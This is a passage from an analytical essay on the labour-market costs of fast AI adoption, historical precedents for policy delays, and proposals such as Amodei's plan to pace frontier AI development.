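where U is the number of workers in the queue and ρ is the rate at which they would finish if there were no crowding. American training records suggest that ρ is about 1.26 a year, for an average of nine or ten months per worker. Z is adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers an economy can retrain and place in new jobs in a year. With a short queue, nearly everyone moves through at the normal rate. As the queue grows, M approaches Z and cannot exceed it. In the main scenario Z is 2.6% of the workforce, the same as the peak of the slower transition. If the queue holds one year's capacity, the average wait is about 17 months. If it holds five years' capacity, the wait is five years.

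By a rough count, the faster transition displaces workers more quickly than this system can place them in jobs. As adoption rises from 10% to 90% of its final level, 28% of the workforce loses its jobs. In the slower transition, this takes 14.6 years, long enough for the system to place up to 38% of the workforce. In the faster one, it takes 4.4 years, and the system can place at most 11.5%. More than half of the workers displaced by the time adoption reaches 90% are therefore still waiting for a job or have given up.

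Workers in the queue occasionally get a chance to leave the labor force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. They take it if it is worth more to them than waiting. Faster adoption makes waiting less attractive because it lengthens the queue. It also sends many retrained workers into other jobs around the same time, which lowers pay there. In the model, if 10% of the workforce moved into occupations that had employed 65% of it, pay in those occupations would fall by about 9%.

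Levy Yeyati used American survey data from January 2024 to estimate what share of displaced workers leave the labor force. About 4% of those aged 20–34 had left, 6% of those aged 35–54, and 18% of those aged 55–67. The weighted average is 8%, and he set the model to produce that rate when automation is slower.

| | Slower transition | Faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| **Time from 10% to 90% adoption** | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
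| **Total displaced, share of workforce** | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| **Displaced in the peak year, share of workforce** | 2.6% | 8.75% |
| **Labor-force exit, share of displaced workers** | 8% | 26% |
| **Labor-force exit, share of workforce** | 2.5% | 8.2% |

In a labor force of 170 million, about the size of America's, the faster transition would push nearly 10 million more people out of work permanently.

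Unlike the harm in Beraja and Zorzi's model, this one affects workers whether or not they are short of money. Even a corporate lawyer with savings has to wait if too many other people are trying to change careers at the same time.

When the queue is crowded, displacing one worker also harms the others in it. Levy Yeyati calculates that displacing one more worker at the peak of the slower transition costs that worker about 1.2 years of average earnings and the rest of the queue another 1.3 years in total. For a displacement five years later, the cost to the others is less than half a year. An employer who ignores these costs may automate at the peak even when waiting would be better for society as a whole.

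### Whether the gains justify the speed

Faster adoption also makes the economy more productive sooner. Before discounting, the faster path adds roughly six years of the full productivity gain. Levy Yeyati calculates how much AI must raise productivity for the benefits of the faster transition to equal its added costs. This break-even gain is 12.0% if the goal is to maximize market output and 7.2% if the goal is to maximize welfare.

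The welfare figure is lower because people who stop working gain free time. Levy Yeyati values this time at 58% of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment in which job applicants chose between different wages and hours. Of the 12.0 points in the output figure, about 8.1 come from workers who leave the labor force and 3.8 from time spent waiting and retraining. The welfare figure includes only 42% of the 8.1 points, or 3.4 points, and all of the 3.8.

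Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with two scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI raises productivity by 4.1% or 9.4% over ten years. With the smaller gain, the faster transition increases neither welfare nor output. With the larger one, it increases welfare but reduces output.

The OECD scenarios date from 2024, and AI has become much more capable since then. A 20% productivity gain would justify the faster transition by both standards, but AI that produced such a gain might also displace more people. If AI eventually did 45% of all work instead of 35%, the gain needed to justify the faster transition would rise to 9.9% for welfare and 17.4% for output.

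The welfare test does not settle whether a transition is fair. It adds up gains and losses across society and gives displaced workers no extra weight, so a transition can pass even if the people who lost their careers receive none of the gains.

### Capacity instead of time

The harm from faster automation depends heavily on how many workers the economy can retrain and place in jobs each year. The table shows how large a gain the faster transition would need to break even at five levels of retraining and placement capacity.

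| Adjustment capacity, share of workforce a year | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% (main scenario) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Doubling capacity cuts the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%, low enough to justify the faster transition even in the smaller OECD scenario. This supports critics who would rather prepare faster than slow AI down, because capacity can substitute for time. The thresholds also fall slightly at the bottom of the table, where capacity is so scarce that many workers give up even when the transition is slower, so slowing down prevents fewer exits.

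However, most of the capacity has to exist before the displaced workers arrive. If it grows by 5% a year during the transition, the welfare threshold falls only to 6.5%. Capacity is also a weaker substitute when adoption is even faster. Shortening the transition from 4.4 to 2.2 years has a welfare threshold of 8.9% even with doubled capacity.

In a labor force of 170 million, doubling capacity would mean moving about 9 million displaced workers a year into new jobs instead of 4.5 million. The main federal program trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 program year, less than 1% of the additional 4.5 million. Most people find new work without a government course, so the program's size is a poor measure of total capacity. But it suggests that governments could not double capacity just by expanding existing courses. They would also need employers to create jobs faster.

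### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured adjustment capacity, which Levy Yeyati names as his main empirical limitation. He chose the capacity levels as scenarios and assumed the shape of the ceiling. Any model that assumes a ceiling will produce longer queues when more people arrive at once, so the longer queues do not prove that the ceiling exists. The French experiment and the research on layoffs give some reason to believe that crowding occurs, but they do not show how severe it would be in a transition to AI.

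The results also depend on other assumptions. If AI eventually does 25% of all work instead of 35%, the welfare threshold falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. The threshold ranges from 6.1% to 9.5% depending on the value placed on free time. An earlier version of the paper, *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), made the stronger claim that the best speed for society is below the one the market would choose. The November version compares particular speeds and does not claim to have found the best one.

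The model probably makes the slower path look worse than it is, because it displaces the same number of people at either speed. Real employers can also reduce their staff by not replacing people who retire. If 2% of workers retire each year, as Lehr and Restrepo assume, ten more years would let about 18% of the original workforce retire, some of them before AI took over their jobs.

Displacement may also be less smooth than an S-shaped curve. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and AI, shows that steady progress in AI can raise unemployment gradually at first and then cause a sudden spike if further improvements change which mix of people and AI makes a firm most productive. Jobs could therefore disappear quickly even if frontier AI progressed slowly, and a government that looked only at the early years could badly underestimate the capacity it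 would need.

### Evidence from 2026

Generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. In Levy Yeyati's faster transition, automation initially displaces about 3% of the workforce a year. If generative AI were already displacing workers on that scale, the effects should be visible. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job displacement.

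They did find that, in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22–25 was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily, and experienced workers had no comparable gap. A gap can also open when employers hire fewer beginners, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs.

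Other American data suggest that changing jobs has become harder. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the arrival of large language models, the rates at which workers find and switch jobs have fallen more for those highly exposed to AI than for others. The highly exposed workers have also changed what they do within their jobs more often. A growing queue would lower the job-finding rate, but so would weak hiring for any other reason.

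The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no clear fall in total employment. This resembles the American pattern. In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (2026). *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) combined surveys on chatbot use in Denmark with official employment records. It found that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero.

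The Canadian result suggests that something other than AI has hurt young job seekers, such as higher interest rates or the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare young people in exposed and less exposed occupations, which rules out causes that affect both groups equally but not causes that hit exposed occupations harder. For example, higher interest rates may have led software companies to hire fewer young programmers. The Danish result covers chatbots, so it is weaker evidence about AI agents, which can replace more of a worker's job.

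The pattern in the United States and France is also the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, when older women suffered and the next generation did not. One likely reason is that AT&T eliminated most of a city's operator jobs at once, whereas employers in 2026 seem mostly to be keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. Graduates who never got a first job do not count as displaced workers, so they do not appear in Levy Yeyati's queue. If this hiring pattern continues, layoff statistics could miss most of the harm from fast adoption.

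### If there are no jobs to move to

All the evidence above comes from economies in which most work still needed people. The zones that lost factories gained jobs in shops and schools, and young women who would once have become operators became secretaries. Levy Yeyati also explicitly assumes that AI does not take over the jobs his retrained workers move into.

AI could break this pattern by becoming able to do the new jobs as well. Suppose a course takes a year and costs a worker $20,000, including lost income, and leads to a job that pays $15,000 a year more than she could otherwise earn. The course pays for itself only if the job lasts at least 16 months. If AI takes over the job after a year, she would have been better off not retraining. Workers who expected this would not enroll, so adding places would not help them.

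If AI comes to do nearly all work, retraining won't help displaced workers, however slow the transition is. A slower transition would still let people earn wages for longer. A five-year delay would let a 50-year-old who earns $60,000 a year earn another $300,000. But such an economy could probably afford to pay her that much without her working, so the delay would help her mainly if nobody had arranged such payments yet.

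Extra time would then be useful mainly for deciding who owns the AI systems, how to tax what they produce, and how to distribute the money. Some measures that suit a smaller disruption would fail. Wage insurance, for example, would pay most displaced workers nothing, because they would have no new job. They would need an income that did not depend on employment, and a legislature could spend a long delay working on training programs without providing one.

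## What happened when governments and industries bought time

Governments, industries and scientists have often delayed something so they could adapt to it or write rules for it. How they used that time gives us some evidence about whether people would use an AI slowdown well.

### Import protection in the United States

American law lets an industry seriously injured by imports ask for temporary tariffs (taxes on imports) or quotas (limits on their quantity). The purpose can be to slow the industry's decline so that workers have time to find other jobs, or to give companies time and money to become competitive again. In *Has Trade Protection Revitalized Domestic Industries?*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Kaplan (1986) concluded that Congress cared more about reviving industries. The study examined whether protection had done so for textiles and clothing, steel, footwear and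 cars.

Trade protection did not revive the steel, shoe or car industries. Steel companies returned for a third round of protection. Shoe imports rose sharply after quotas ended in 1981. After five years of limits on Japanese car imports, American carmakers planned to buy more of their small cars from foreign producers.

Kaplan's explanation is mainly about incentives. Suppose a company earns 5 cents on each dollar of sales. If a quota lets it raise prices by 1%, its profit rises by about 20%, whether or not it modernizes. A machine that cuts costs by 10% does so with or without the quota, so protection adds little reason to buy one. Protection may make it easier to pay for the machine, but several of these companies had money and spent it on other things. U.S. Steel bought an oil company in 1982. General Motors spent more than $5 billion on a data-processing firm and a defense electronics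 company, and Ford and Chrysler announced plans to buy back their own shares.

Foreign competitors adapted too. The shoe quotas covered only Taiwan and South Korea, so factories in other countries made up the difference. Korean manufacturers also put less leather in some athletic shoes to escape the limits. Japanese carmakers could ship only a fixed number of cars, so they began offering larger and more expensive ones, the kind on which American companies made most of their profit.

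Shoe companies invested more under the quotas, but Reynolds reports in *Safeguards*, a history of such protection, that their output per worker rose only 1% between 1975 and 1979. The International Trade Commission, the federal agency that judges these cases, found the industry "by no means healthy" and recommended two more years of limits on Taiwanese shoes. The president let the limits lapse. Imports eventually took 98.5% of the American market.

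Steel producers got another chance in March 2002, when President George W. Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30%. He removed them after 21 months, after the World Trade Organization ruled against them and the European Union threatened to retaliate. In the meantime, steel companies had merged and renegotiated their labor contracts. The commission noted that the tariffs had not necessarily caused these changes, and 30 steel companies had filed for bankruptcy between 1999 and 2002, which gave the industry a reason to merge even without tariffs.

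Later research mostly agrees with Kaplan. *Scoring 50 years of US industrial policy, 1970-2020* (Hufbauer and Jung) found that import protection usually failed to create a competitive industry. The main evidence on the other side is *Innovation through Protection* (Liebman and Reynolds, 2013), which studied firms that received temporary protection between 1975 and 2005. It found that tariffs led these firms to spend more on research and development, while quotas had little effect. Most of the protection Kaplan studied was quotas, so he may have been looking at the less effective kind. But in a 2010 draft of the Liebman and Reynolds paper, tariffs were also associated with lower investment in buildings and equipment.

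### What the delay did for workers

The failures that critics cite are only partial evidence against slowing AI, because supporters of a slowdown want workers to have time to adapt, which is closer to the purpose that Congress cared about less. If every shoe factory closes, protection has failed to revive the industry, but it has still done the workers some good if most of them have retired or found other jobs by then.

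Golding (1982), in *The Effectiveness of Escape Clause Relief in Promoting Adjustment to Import Competition*, studied five industries that had received import protection between 1955 and 1961. Bicycle makers modernized. The carpet, sheet glass and stainless steel flatware industries shrank, and each lost more than half its firms. Watchmaking did some of both. Many of the workers and machines in these industries were old, so Golding thought the extra years may have reduced unemployment by letting workers retire and machines wear out. He did not measure how many workers this helped.

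Golding also found that protection can hold back the wrong competitors. Traditional carpet and glass makers lost most of their business to new products from other American companies. Import limits did nothing to stop those products.

Few workers used the time to retrain. In 1980 and 1981, Trade Adjustment Assistance cost about $1.5 billion a year, but according to Kaplan about 99% of that went to longer unemployment benefits. Of the workers who received help, 1.4% completed a retraining program, and 36% of those, or about one in 200 recipients, took a job they had trained for. Many of the others returned to their old employers, which suggests that they did not want to change occupation or expected the layoff to be temporary.

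### Harley-Davidson

Harley-Davidson is the usual example of protection that worked. It lost money in 1981 and 1982 and was close to bankruptcy. In April 1983 President Reagan approved five years of extra tariffs on large imported motorcycles, starting at 45% and falling to 10%. Reynolds writes that Harley redesigned nearly every part of its motorcycles, improved its factories, restructured its debt and sold shares to the public. In March 1987 the company asked the government to end the tariffs, and they stopped that October, about six months early.

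The tariffs probably deserve only a small part of the credit for Harley-Davidson's recovery. Kitano and Ohashi (2009), in *Did US safeguards resuscitate Harley-Davidson in the 1980s?*, used data on sales and prices to simulate the market without the tariffs. They found that buyers did not see large Japanese motorcycles as close substitutes for Harleys, so making the Japanese ones more expensive sent few customers to Harley. In a draft of the study, *Did U.S. Safeguard Resuscitate Harley Davidson in the 1980s?* (2007), they estimated that the tariffs raised Harley's sales and profit by about 6%. Japanese companies also avoided the tariffs by selling more motorcycles with engines just below the 700 cc limit.

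Most of Harley's improvement came from changes the company made itself. It had begun redesigning its engines in 1980, three years before the tariffs. It also started using statistics to check quality and stopped holding large stocks of parts, and the share of defective motorcycles fell from about half to less than 2%.

The simulation covers customers' behavior but not lenders'. Harley was deep in debt, and its banks may have been more patient because they knew it had five years of protection ahead. Harley said it needed the tariffs to complete its changes, but a company that asked for protection has good reason to say so afterwards. The fairest conclusion is that the extra time helped Harley because it already had a plan, and would not have worked without one.

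Harley survived, but it also cut its workforce by half during the recovery, so even the best-known success gives little evidence about whether workers can use extra time.

### Ten years to end the textile quotas

In the early 1960s, rich countries began limiting imports of cotton textiles from poorer ones under an international agreement. They presented the limits as temporary, but extended them to other fibers and kept them for more than thirty years. In 1994 they agreed to abolish the quotas over ten years, starting in January 1995. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* says that members should allow for "continuous autonomous industrial adjustment" during those ten years.

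The countries with quotas had to bring their textile imports under normal trade rules in four stages: 16% in 1995, 17% in 1998, 18% in 2002 and the remaining 49% on January 1, 2005. But each country could choose which products to include at each stage, and it could count products that had never been under a quota. *Assuring Development Gains from the International Trading System and Trade Negotiations* (2004), a paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, calculates that these countries kept quotas on about 80% of the restricted goods until the last day. They had met the 51% target for the first three stages mostly with goods that were already free of quotas.

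In March 2004, textile associations from the United States, Turkey and Mexico said the industry needed more time and called for the quotas to continue until the end of 2007. Retailers answered that companies had wasted the ten years. Some poorer countries also wanted help, because they had built clothing industries that depended on the quotas. Bangladesh's clothing exports had grown from $1 million in 1978 to $4.5 billion in 2001, partly because quotas limited its stronger competitors. Kaplow warned that relief encourages people to invest in whatever it protects, and in this case whole countries had done so.

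The change was sudden when the quotas ended, even though everyone had known the date for a decade. Harrigan and Barrows found in *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (2009) that the prices of Chinese goods that had been under quota fell 38% in 2005. In response, the EU and China agreed in June 2005 to restrict Chinese textile exports until the end of 2007 (DW, 2005, *EU, China Settle Textiles Row*). That was the date the associations had asked for, though the limits applied only to China. The United States signed a similar agreement in November covering 34 products until the end of 2008 (Jones, 2006, *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China*).

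American jobs in textiles and clothing had meanwhile fallen from roughly 1.5 million in 1995 to 700,000 in 2004. Production moved to Mexico and the Caribbean, which had preferential access to the American market, and the remaining factories needed fewer people. The ten years therefore partly succeeded in spreading out job losses, since many workers had left before the last quotas ended. But governments had promised to open their markets gradually, and they did most of it on the day those quotas ended.

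The textile schedule had a fixed end date and a monitoring body, but neither made governments act sooner. Governments had written an obligation they could meet without doing the difficult part. A government that slowed AI for ten years to let employers and workers adjust could make the same mistake, for example by counting people who enrolled in courses rather than people who found new work.

### The recombinant DNA pause

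Scientists have sometimes used a delay much better. By 1974, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some planned to put genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that live in the human gut, and nobody knew whether such bacteria could spread disease. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other prominent scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

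The letter also said what should happen during the pause. It asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, to form a committee to assess the dangers and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The NIH set up the committee that October. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California.

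Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference replaced a pause on some genetic engineering experiments with precautions that increased with the danger. A low-risk experiment needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while a riskier one required a sealed laboratory with filtered air. Participants agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. Scientists also developed weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, 23 months after the letter that called for the pause, and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety accumulated.

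Researchers had strong reasons to agree on rules quickly. Until they did, they could not do some of the most exciting experiments in biology, and many feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they failed. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and their leaders knew each other, so a scientist who broke the pause would have risked their reputation and funding.

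The meeting was much less successful as a way to consult the public. The organizers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and most of the people deciding how much risk to accept wanted to do the experiments. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a say only later, after the city council stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976 and appointed a review board made up mostly of laypeople. The board questioned experts for several months and recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with some added precautions. The council adopted its advice a month later. This shows that a city can pause a technology, hold an informed discussion and reach a decision in well under a year, at least when the question is as narrow as which laboratories may operate.

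### British embryo research

Britain let research on human embryos continue during the years it took to write rules for it. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in England in 1978. Doctors had fertilized the egg outside the body, which also made it possible to study embryos in a laboratory. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 people under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. The committee included doctors, scientists, lawyers, social workers and a theologian.

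The committee's 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, around when the first trace of the spinal cord appears. Members disagreed about whether any research was acceptable, and Warnock argued that the public would find a clear limit easier to trust than a vague one.

In February 1985, the British House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have banned research on human embryos. The bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Within weeks, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority that inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit on embryo research. Scientists also began a campaign to explain the purpose of the research to politicians. In April 1990, days before a decisive vote, a London hospital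 reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. The Commons approved research by 364 votes to 193, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

Many people apparently changed their minds in the eight years between the committee's appointment and the law. Supporters of a slowdown can point to the value of a long public debate, and critics can answer that research continued during it. Both are partly right, because the voluntary limit allowed research to continue but kept the most controversial work from happening before Parliament decided. The limit restricted scientists almost not at all, since nobody managed to keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for close to 14 days until 2016. A limit on AI capabilities would be harder to accept, because developers expect to reach it within months.

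### Amazon and facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped American police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. Researchers had found that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other people. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress enough time to pass suitable rules.

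Members of Congress introduced bills, including one to ban federal use of facial recognition, but none passed. In May 2021 Amazon extended its halt until further notice. Five years after the original announcement, there was still no federal law on how police may use the technology. Several states did pass laws, including Virginia and Maine, which restricted police use in 2021, though Virginia loosened its rules the following year.

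Amazon was waiting for Congress to act but had no power over it. Congress lost nothing by doing nothing, and the halt put little pressure on police departments, which could buy similar software from other companies. Microsoft made a slightly different promise, that it would not sell to the police until there was a national law. This avoided an arbitrary end date but did not bring the law any closer.

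### Swiss genetically modified crops

Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially in November 2005, with 55.7% in favor. Research could continue, and the government spent about 12 million francs on a national program to study the crops' benefits and risks. In 2010 parliament extended the ban by three years, partly to wait for the results.

The program finished in 2012. It found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic modification, and concluded that the crops available then would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit. Parliament extended the ban anyway, and did so again in 2017, 2021 and 2025. The ban now runs until the end of 2030, 25 years after the vote.

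Researchers used the time to answer the question the government had asked them, but no one had said in advance what answer would end the ban. Renewing it was the easiest choice each time because many farmers liked being able to sell their food as unmodified, most consumers were content, and the few people who wanted to grow genetically modified crops had little influence.

The ban began with a popular vote, and Swiss citizens could have used another to end it, so it was not simply a failure. If they do not want the crops, a series of short bans lets them refuse cautiously while leaving the decision open. But the ban continued after the evidence arrived, which matters for people who accept a temporary ban because they expect it to end at that point. In 2025 the government published a draft law that would permit some plants bred with newer gene-editing methods, so rules may eventually replace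 part of the ban.

### Postponing the EU's high-risk rules

The EU recently delayed rules for AI rather than the technology itself. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to test the systems for errors and bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to start in August 2026.

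Companies needed technical standards that explained how to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organizations to write them by April 2025, but the organizations missed the deadline. Many national governments had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed delaying the duties until the standards and other guidance were ready, or until a final date if they were not ready by then. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates of December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and August 2, 2028, for AI inside products such as medical devices.

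Lawmakers were right to reject a start date that depended on the standards being ready. Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that must comply, and each month of delay would have saved those companies money. The fixed dates weaken the incentive to delay, but the EU has now shown that it will move a date when the standards are late. The delay also hurts workers, because an applicant whom hiring software rejects in error will not have the protection that the Act promised until December 2027.

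It is too early to say whether the EU will use the 16 months well. The task is clear, the organizations responsible for it are known, and they had already drafted some of the standards, but all of this was also true before the missed deadline.

### After the 2023 call for a pause

The March 2023 open letter proposing a six-month AI pause gives a rough idea of what happens without a delay. It asked laboratories to use the pause to write shared safety rules, and asked governments to create AI regulators, systems for auditing models, liability rules, and institutions that could cope with economic disruption. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory announced a pause.

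Governments and companies still did some of what the letter asked. In July 2023, leading American companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing their models. In September, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar ones. Britain held an international summit in November and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a meeting in Seoul to publish safety policies, and the EU's AI Act became law that summer.

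President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Of everything the letter requested, the institutions to handle economic disruption made the least progress, and economists were still calling for them in 2026.

This history weakens the claim that nobody can write rules while AI advances. The March 2023 letter probably helped by drawing attention to the subject, but its timing supports the critics' doubts about short pauses. A six-month pause starting then would have ended in September, before the British summit, the testing institutes or the final negotiations on the AI Act. A laboratory that paused would have restarted with little more than voluntary promises in place. However, the models improved far more than the rules did between 2023 and 2026, as supporters of a slowdown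 had predicted.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Purpose of the delay | Length | What people did meanwhile | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe quotas, United States** | Let companies become competitive | 4 years | Invested more, but productivity barely rose | Imports took over the market |
| **Harley-Davidson** | Let the company recover | 4½ years | New engines, better factories, half the workforce | Harley asked for an early end |
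| **Textile quotas** | Let industries adjust | 10 years | Governments kept most quotas until the last day | New limits on China |
| **Recombinant DNA** | Assess dangers and write rules | 7 months, and 16 more to final guidelines | Safety levels, weakened bacteria | Research resumed under the guidelines |
| **British embryo research** | Let Parliament decide | 8 years, with research continuing | Warnock report, voluntary licensing | 1990 Act |
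| **Amazon's halt** | Give Congress time | 1 year, then indefinite | Some state laws, no federal one | No end date |
| **Swiss crop ban** | Study risks and benefits | 5 years, extended to 25 | Research program | In force until 2030 |
| **EU high-risk rules** | Finish the standards | 16 months or more | Standards still in progress | New dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| **2023 call for a pause** | Write safety rules | Never began | Voluntary policies, testing institutes, AI Act | Models kept improving |

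People used the time best in the recombinant DNA and embryo cases, and arguably at Harley. In all three, a particular group had a clear task. The NIH committee had to write guidelines, the Warnock committee had to recommend a policy, and Harley's managers had to save their company. Amazon left the task to Congress, which had not agreed to take it on. But a clear task was not always enough, since the Swiss researchers and the European standards organizations also had one.

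Deadlines have also had mixed results. The date of the Asilomar meeting forced scientists to agree on something within months, and the tariffs protecting Harley-Davidson fell every year. But the textile quotas had the firmest deadline of all, and governments waited until it arrived before acting. Amazon, the Swiss parliament and the EU moved their deadlines, while Britain passed its law without setting a date for it.

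A small community of experts made it easier to reach agreement and to notice anyone who broke it. Berg could reach most of the relevant laboratories with one letter, and British inspectors had only a few dozen clinics to visit. Frontier AI is similarly small, with only a handful of companies training the most capable models, but adoption involves millions of employers and retraining involves even more workers. The recombinant DNA pause is therefore a better precedent for safety rules at AI laboratories than for helping workers such as truck drivers adapt.

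The clearest difference between the cases is who would suffer if nothing got done. Biologists could not do their experiments until they had rules, British scientists faced a ban if they failed to win the public's trust, and Harley faced bankruptcy. All of them could act to prevent these outcomes. In the other cases, the people who could act were comfortable with the delay. Textile producers kept their quotas, Swiss farmers kept their label, and members of Congress lost nothing by ignoring facial recognition. Capture theory predicts that such groups will ask for more time.

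But a strong incentive to adapt helps only if adapting is possible. American shoe companies knew that they would lose business when the quotas ended, and some of them invested. They still could not compete with the lower wages in Taiwan and South Korea, and no machine then available would have made up the difference. Displaced workers may be in the same position. A 58-year-old driver has every reason to prepare for driverless trucks, but may live in a town with no other job that pays as well. More time will not help the driver much unless someone creates such jobs or pays for an early retirement.

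### How far these cases can be trusted

Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when the explanations come after the outcomes. An irrelevant feature present in four of the nine cases would have a 4 in 84 chance, or about 5%, of being present in all three successes. Someone who checked ten unrelated features of this kind would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one that seemed to explain every success. The idea that the right people must suffer from inaction deserves more confidence than a chance pattern because there is also a reason to expect it. But it still needs testing on cases that weren't used to form it.

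The cases are also famous. People remember Asilomar because it seemed to work, and economists studied steel and textiles because those industries kept asking for help. A random sample of delays might look better or worse, since it would include many that attracted no attention, such as a grace period that businesses used to comply with a new rule.

No one can observe what would have happened without the delay. Biologists might have agreed on guidelines while continuing their experiments, as British embryo researchers did. No serious accident with recombinant DNA followed, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small. The shoe industry failed despite its quotas, but without them it might have collapsed faster and put more people out of work at once.

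The largest gap in the evidence is what happened to workers. Historians can tell whether rule-makers used their time because laws and guidelines have dates, but hardly anyone followed the employees of protected factories to find out how many had retired, retrained or moved by the time protection ended. Economists could track workers affected by AI using individual employment records like those Autor and colleagues used to study Chinese imports, but governments would have to start collecting data on who is at risk before a slowdown begins.

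## Which slowdown buys which kind of time

Even if people use the time well, each kind of slowdown helps only some of them. For example, waiting to train a new model gives time to safety researchers but not to truck drivers, while a limit on layoffs does the reverse. By December 2026, politicians, AI company employees and Amodei had proposed several kinds of slowdown, which differ in what they would slow, how long they would last and what would end them.

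### Amodei's pacing plan

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wants a slower pace rather than a halt, and in November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable."

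A November essay outlines a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block both training and release. A company could not use a much stronger new model to help build the next one until a waiting period had passed. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Once its models reached set capability thresholds, a company also could not train or deploy stronger ones until its safety and security had improved to match.

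Amodei is open to capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that he prefers to block training until safeguards are ready, because that gives companies a reason to build safer models.

The waiting period would slow the frontier by less than its length, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build its next model with the old model's help, or 120 days with the new one's. After a 90-day wait it has done half the work, and the new model helps it finish the rest in 60 days. The total is 150 days, so the 90-day wait has cost only 30. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of W days costs

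W × (1 − 1/s)

days. When s is 10, a 90-day wait costs 81 days. The rule therefore does little while AI merely assists researchers and much more once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei thinks progress could get out of control.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety and security work. In the first example, it would delay the next model by less than five days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days over six generations of models. The actual delay would be shorter if the company made progress during the waits. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems altogether. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow.

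Short delays can still help people who have work waiting. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said the delay helped the company move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety work.

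None of this gives workers more time to change jobs. The waiting period would not keep a new model from customers, so an employer could use the model to replace staff while the developer was still waiting to use it for research.

The plan could also help foreign developers catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Three 81-day waits would add up to eight months, enough to erase a six-month lead. He proposes slowing China as well, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for this purpose.

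### The employees' letter

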